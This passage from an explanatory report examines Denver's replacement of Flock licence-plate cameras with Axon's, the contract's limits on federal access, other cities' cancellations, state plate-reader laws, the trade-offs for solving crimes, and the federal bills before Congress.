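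Sarah Parady, who voted against the contract, objected that it left any expansion to the police and the mayor. Kevin Flynn, who voted for it, argued in The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026) that the contract had "stronger safeguards and recourse than an ordinance will have". He has a point about Axon, because a contract can penalise the company and let the city cancel. But the contract expires after a year, and the next one could have weaker terms. An ordinance would bind the police and future mayors whichever company supplied the cameras.

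Chris Hinds, who also voted "yes", told constituents that the city needed both, and that Parady and Serena Gonzales-Gutierrez were already working on an ordinance. Focal News' *Denver Councilmembers Push Warrant Requirement for License Plate Surveillance Searches* (2026) reported on 1 December that members had proposed requiring a warrant to search the records. The article doesn't name the members, so it is weak evidence of how far the proposal has got.

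### What the Axon contract says about federal access

Axon must delete Denver's records after 21 days, instead of Flock's 30, unless police need them for an active investigation. Only Denver police and the fire department's arson investigators may search them, and they must enter a case number and a reason. Axon may not sell the data or use it to train AI. Los Angeles police have drafted a similar ban on AI training for their vendors, according to Gioino.

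Johnston promised that no federal agency or agent could get the data "now or ever", but the contract does not go that far. *Last night's vote on Axon* (2026), from Hinds's newsletter Denver's Perfect 10, quotes the clause on immigration. The clause forbids Axon to share personal information for immigration enforcement, "except as required by applicable federal or state law" or to comply with a subpoena, warrant or order signed by a judge or magistrate.

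The requirement for a judge's signature is useful because immigration officials can issue some subpoenas themselves. Axon would have grounds to refuse those subpoenas until a court enforced them, and it has pledged to fight subpoenas in court. If it lost, it would have to hand over the records. A separate clause forbids Axon to help out-of-state investigations into abortion and other protected health care, but it covers federal investigations only "to the extent constitutionally permissible". Deleting the records before an order arrives is the surest protection, because no city contract can override a valid federal court order.

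### What a new vendor changes

The switch to Axon solved the problem that had angered Denver most, because Axon has no national lookup tool through which a sheriff's deputy in Texas could search the city's cameras. Only the city's own investigators have access, which also resolves the auditor's complaint about other Colorado agencies. In February the mayor's office still planned to give access to agencies in the state that accepted Denver's standards, according to Axios' *Denver cuts ties with Flock* (2026), so the terms became stricter before the vote.

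The new cameras still record every passing driver, and a Denver officer could still search for an ex-partner or run a search as a favour to a federal agent. Requiring a case number makes both kinds of search harder, but an officer can enter a number from an unrelated case. Axon's cameras can also stream live video, which concerned at least one council member.

Denver also knows less about the new cameras than about the old ones, which outsiders have taken apart. In Denver7's *Denver City Council narrowly approves Axon contract to replace Flock cameras*, Axon said its system "records vehicle information only" and does not match the faces of people who happen to appear in its pictures. Flock had made similar statements about its plate readers, but the camera stolen in 2026 turned out to detect people. Axon's statement may be accurate, but Hinds only repeated it to his constituents as the company's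 answer.

Denver now depends more on a single company. Axon holds a five-year, $27 million contract for the city's body cameras and Tasers, and it will store the plate records on the same platform as the body-camera video, according to Colorado Politics' *Denver ends contract with license plate camera vendor Flock* (2026). The Berkeley Police Accountability Board raised a similar concern about depending on Flock, which would have run that city's plate readers, fixed cameras, community video and drones on one platform. A city that relied on one company for so many systems would find it expensive to leave, even if its plate-reader contract lasted only a year.

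*As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (Diaz, 2026) reports that privacy experts told NPR Flock's competitors are no better. *Axon Is Another License Plate Surveillance Company* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a writer who compared the switch to Axon to a gambling addict changing betting sites. The comparison is fair about data collection, but it ignores data sharing. Far fewer officers can look up drivers in a network that only Denver can search than in one open to thousands of agencies. That advantage will last only as long as Axon does not build a national network and Denver does not join one.

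### How many cities have left

The San Francisco Standard has the best count of cancellations, having found 82 terminated Flock contracts in 28 states. That is less than 2 per cent of the more than 5,000 communities with Flock cameras. Axios reported that DeFlock counted 23 more cases between July and late August. DeFlock's figure includes governments that rejected a contract or only switched cameras off, so adding it to the 82 would be misleading.

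Renewals are harder to count, because a city that keeps its cameras rarely makes the news. Langley's claim that Flock gains ten customers for each one it loses does not show how many existing customers renewed. West Hollywood, California, renewed without amendment despite angry council meetings. A lawyer suggested to Gioino that this was partly because the county sheriff, who polices the city, had come to rely on the cameras.

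Cancelling a Flock contract also does not always mean giving up plate readers:

| City | Decision | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain View, California | Ended its contract by a unanimous vote, February 2026 | None announced with the vote |
| Tempe, Arizona | Decided to take its cameras down, August 2026 | None; the council debated a ban in September |
| Reno, Nevada | Replaced Flock by 5 votes to 2, October 2026 | Axon, in an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement that includes plate readers |
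| Cleveland, Ohio | The mayor's administration proposed leaving Flock, November 2026 | Axon, if approved |
| Fresno, California | Replaced Flock, December 2026 | Axon |

The details come from *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (City of Mountain View, 2026); Fortune (2026); *Flock is out in Reno* (Heath, 2026); *Cleveland looks to drop Flock, use Axon license plate readers* (Lewis and Castele, 2026); and *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents* (Morano, 2026). Reno's eight-year term gives residents far fewer chances to reconsider than Denver's one-year contract.

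Cities that end a contract with Flock can have trouble getting the cameras removed. Flock took down its cameras in Denver on the day the contract ended, but officials in Verona, Wisconsin, had to ask repeatedly for theirs to be removed. 404 Media obtained emails that included a Flock work order to maintain the cameras instead of removing them. Several cities have put black rubbish bags over their cameras because they were unsure whether they could legally take them down or stop them recording.

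### State laws already in force

State law can limit every vendor and police department at once, and it stays in force when a contract ends. The table lists one law for each kind of control.

| What the law controls | Law | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before purchase | California Civil Code, in force since 2016 | "An opportunity for public comment" at a public meeting before a programme starts |
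| Retention period | New Hampshire, enacted in 2016 | Police must delete records within three minutes unless they lead to an arrest or meet another narrow exception |
| Sharing outside the state | Illinois Vehicle Code, in force since January 2024 | Outside police must first promise in writing not to use the data to enforce abortion bans or immigration status |
| Grounds for a search | Virginia Code, in force since July 2025 | No warrant, but police need a listed purpose, such as a criminal investigation based on reasonable suspicion |
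| Published logs | Virginia Code | Police report yearly figures to the state, but the logs are exempt from public-records requests |
| Audits | Virginia Code | Each agency must audit its own use at least every 30 days |
| Security | California Civil Code | Operators must maintain "reasonable security procedures and practices" |
| Penalties | California Civil Code | A person harmed by a violation can sue for at least $2,500 |

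Several California police agencies have failed to comply with the state's law on licence-plate cameras. In 2020 the state auditor examined four agencies, including Fresno's police, and found that none had a policy meeting all the law's requirements. The state's attorney general reads the law as allowing police to share plate data only with other California agencies, and in October 2025 he sued the city of El Cajon for sharing its data with police in other states. Outside agencies also searched Mountain View's data, though the city's officials had not intended to share it with them.

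The California law's approval rule is weak too, because a council can hear every objection and still buy the cameras. Some cities require more. *Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance* (2026) reports that the Alaskan city's assembly approved oversight and reporting rules for surveillance tools such as drones and AI programs in November. *Salt Lake City proposes new rules for the license plate cameras* (Rikard-Bell, 2026) reports that Salt Lake City's council has considered a draft ordinance on plate readers.

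In August 2025, when the Illinois law had been in force for about 20 months, an audit by the Secretary of State's office found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to the state's data. A written promise offers little protection if the vendor gives access to an agency that never made it. The case is also a good reason for outside audits, since the police departments that shared the data had not reported the problem.

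Virginia's audits are more frequent, but each department checks its own officers. The state also limits the grounds for a search, which could prevent one like that in Tulsa County, where the deputy knew only that a car had a California plate. An auditor could enforce that limit only if officers gave fuller reasons than the "cj" and "inv" in Norfolk's logs. Residents cannot check the searches themselves because the logs are exempt from public-records requests.

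Of these rules, New Hampshire's depends least on good behaviour, because it requires police to delete records within three minutes. Once the records are deleted, officers cannot misuse them, hackers cannot steal them and federal courts cannot demand them. There is little public evidence on whether police comply, but an inspector could check by looking for older records on the system, which is much easier than judging why an officer ran a search.

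California's security rule is harder to enforce because "reasonable" security is a vague standard. The FTC's order against Verkada was more specific, but it came only after a breach. The right to sue is also hard to use, since drivers seldom learn that anyone has searched for them.

Colorado has not filled these gaps. A state bill, SB26-070, would have limited the sharing of plate records and, except in emergencies, required a warrant to search historical ones. Its sponsors dropped it on 29 April 2026, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), which had supported the bill. Denver's protections therefore still depend largely on its one-year contract.

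### Flock's changes of August 2026

Flock has made some changes without waiting for legislators. In August it made misuse detection mandatory for customers. It has also shortened the default retention period "in some places", according to Axios, but customers can reject the shorter period. Langley told Gioino that communities would still choose their own retention periods, sharing rules and offence filters, which block searches for particular kinds of offence.

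The mandatory change therefore affects how police supervise their officers. Customers still decide how much data exists and who can search it, so a police chief can choose to keep records for 30 days and share them nationwide.

Langley defended the one-week period with Flock's finding that over 90 per cent of searches without a full plate take place "within a week". That suggests a one-week limit would make little difference to most detectives looking for an unknown car. The finding does not cover searches for a full plate, which officers used to follow Sklar and the driver in Tulsa County. A month of records reveals the most about a person in these full-plate searches, so a shorter period would protect drivers most there.

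DeFlock rejected the changes, writing on X, "No guardrails. No regulations." It considers the cameras unconstitutional and wants them removed, whatever their settings. The ACLU has moved in the same direction. It says that in February 2026 it published a model law to regulate plate readers, but that in September its lawyer Chad Marlow told a Senate subcommittee that the best protection was to ban them.

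### What strict limits would cost

Police argue that such a ban would leave victims without justice. Denver's officials say that Flock's cameras helped them recover 446 stolen vehicles, make 528 arrests and seize 63 guns from the summer of 2024 onwards. In 2025 plate readers contributed to 16 homicide investigations, more than 40 per cent of the city's total. Police Chief Ron Thomas said police had used the readers to solve serious crimes in which there was otherwise "little to no evidence". The figures do not show how many cases would have failed without the cameras, but even a few more unsolved murders would be a serious harm.

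Maria Alicia, a resident and business owner, also told Denver's council that removing the cameras would "simply make serious crimes harder to solve". Hinds wrote that people whose cars are stolen expect the police to do everything they can to get them back. Flock said its technology had helped find six abducted children in Colorado in five months. In Austin, Texas, which ended its Flock contract in June 2025, Mayor Kirk Watson said plate readers could have helped police catch three suspects in a shooting spree sooner.

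These rules would hinder investigations to different degrees. If burglars broke into a family's home on the first night of a two-week holiday, a seven-day limit would erase any record of the burglars' car before the family returned. After the Brown University shooting on 13 December 2025, a seven-day limit would have left police with only the suspect's most recent trips past the cameras, and New Hampshire's three-minute limit would have left them with no records. A warrant requirement would have preserved all the records, and police hunting a gunman could have used an emergency exception.

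Salt Lake City's police chief, Brian Redd, said the cameras were worth the investment (Rikard-Bell, 2026, *As Salt Lake City weighs limits on license plate cameras*). Tempe's mayor, Corey Woods, accepted that they had helped officers but concluded that "the risk of misuse is too great". Tempe's police chief and some council members then disagreed over the proposed ban, which would be Arizona's first (Adams, 2026, *Tempe councilmembers, police chief at odds over proposed ALPR ban*). Woods and Redd could agree on how useful the cameras are and still reach opposite decisions, because they weigh an unsolved crime against a misused search differently.

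### The bills in Congress

Members of both parties have proposed federal limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026) links the growing scrutiny to reports of misuse.

| Bill | Sponsors | Introduced or announced in 2026 | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act | Tim Burchett, Republican | 21 July | No federal purchase, use or access; no federal money for state and local systems |
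| Flock-Off Act | Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, Republicans | August | No federal money for plate readers; federally funded ones removed or shut down within 180 days |
| No FLOCK Act | Two members of Congress | 16 September | Highway money tied to state limits on plate readers |
| Warrant bill | Greg Steube, Republican | Late September | Police need a warrant to use plate readers |
| Ban Flock Act | Bernie Sanders, Jeff Merkley and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Around the start of October | No federal use and no federal funding |

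These terms come from the Washington Examiner's *Your car is being tracked without a warrant* (2026), Police1's *Bipartisan ‘Flock-Off Act’ would block federal funding for ALPR systems*, Constantin and TechSpot's *Federal judge calls Flock search unconstitutional*. Despite their names, the Flock-Off Act covers every vendor's plate readers, and the Ban Flock Act, as TechSpot describes its terms, would not ban a city's cameras. The Washington Times (2026) noted in August that no bill then before Congress would prohibit the cameras themselves.

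A city that pays for its cameras with local taxes could keep them under any of the funding bans. Denver could probably find $150,000 a year without federal help, while a small town that relies on a policing grant might have to give up its cameras. Burchett's bill would also bar federal agencies from accessing plate readers, which is closer to what worried Denver's council. But it would be harder to stop an agent from asking a local officer to run a search.

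The No FLOCK Act could put more pressure on the states, which depend heavily on federal highway money. Congress also used highway money in 1984 to get states to raise the drinking age to 21, and the Supreme Court upheld that law. Steube's bill would go furthest in directly limiting police searches. If it covered every use of a plate reader, it could also stop officers from acting on a stolen-car alert, something even Judge Hill's ruling would probably allow without a warrant.

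None of the five has become law, and any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January will lapse. On 21 May this year, the House transportation committee rejected an amendment by Scott Perry, a Republican, and Jesús García, a Democrat, that would have denied federal highway funding to states and cities using plate readers. In *Rick Larsen Helps Sink Bipartisan Ban on Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026), Demand Progress blamed Larsen, a Democrat from Washington State, for casting a key vote against the amendment.
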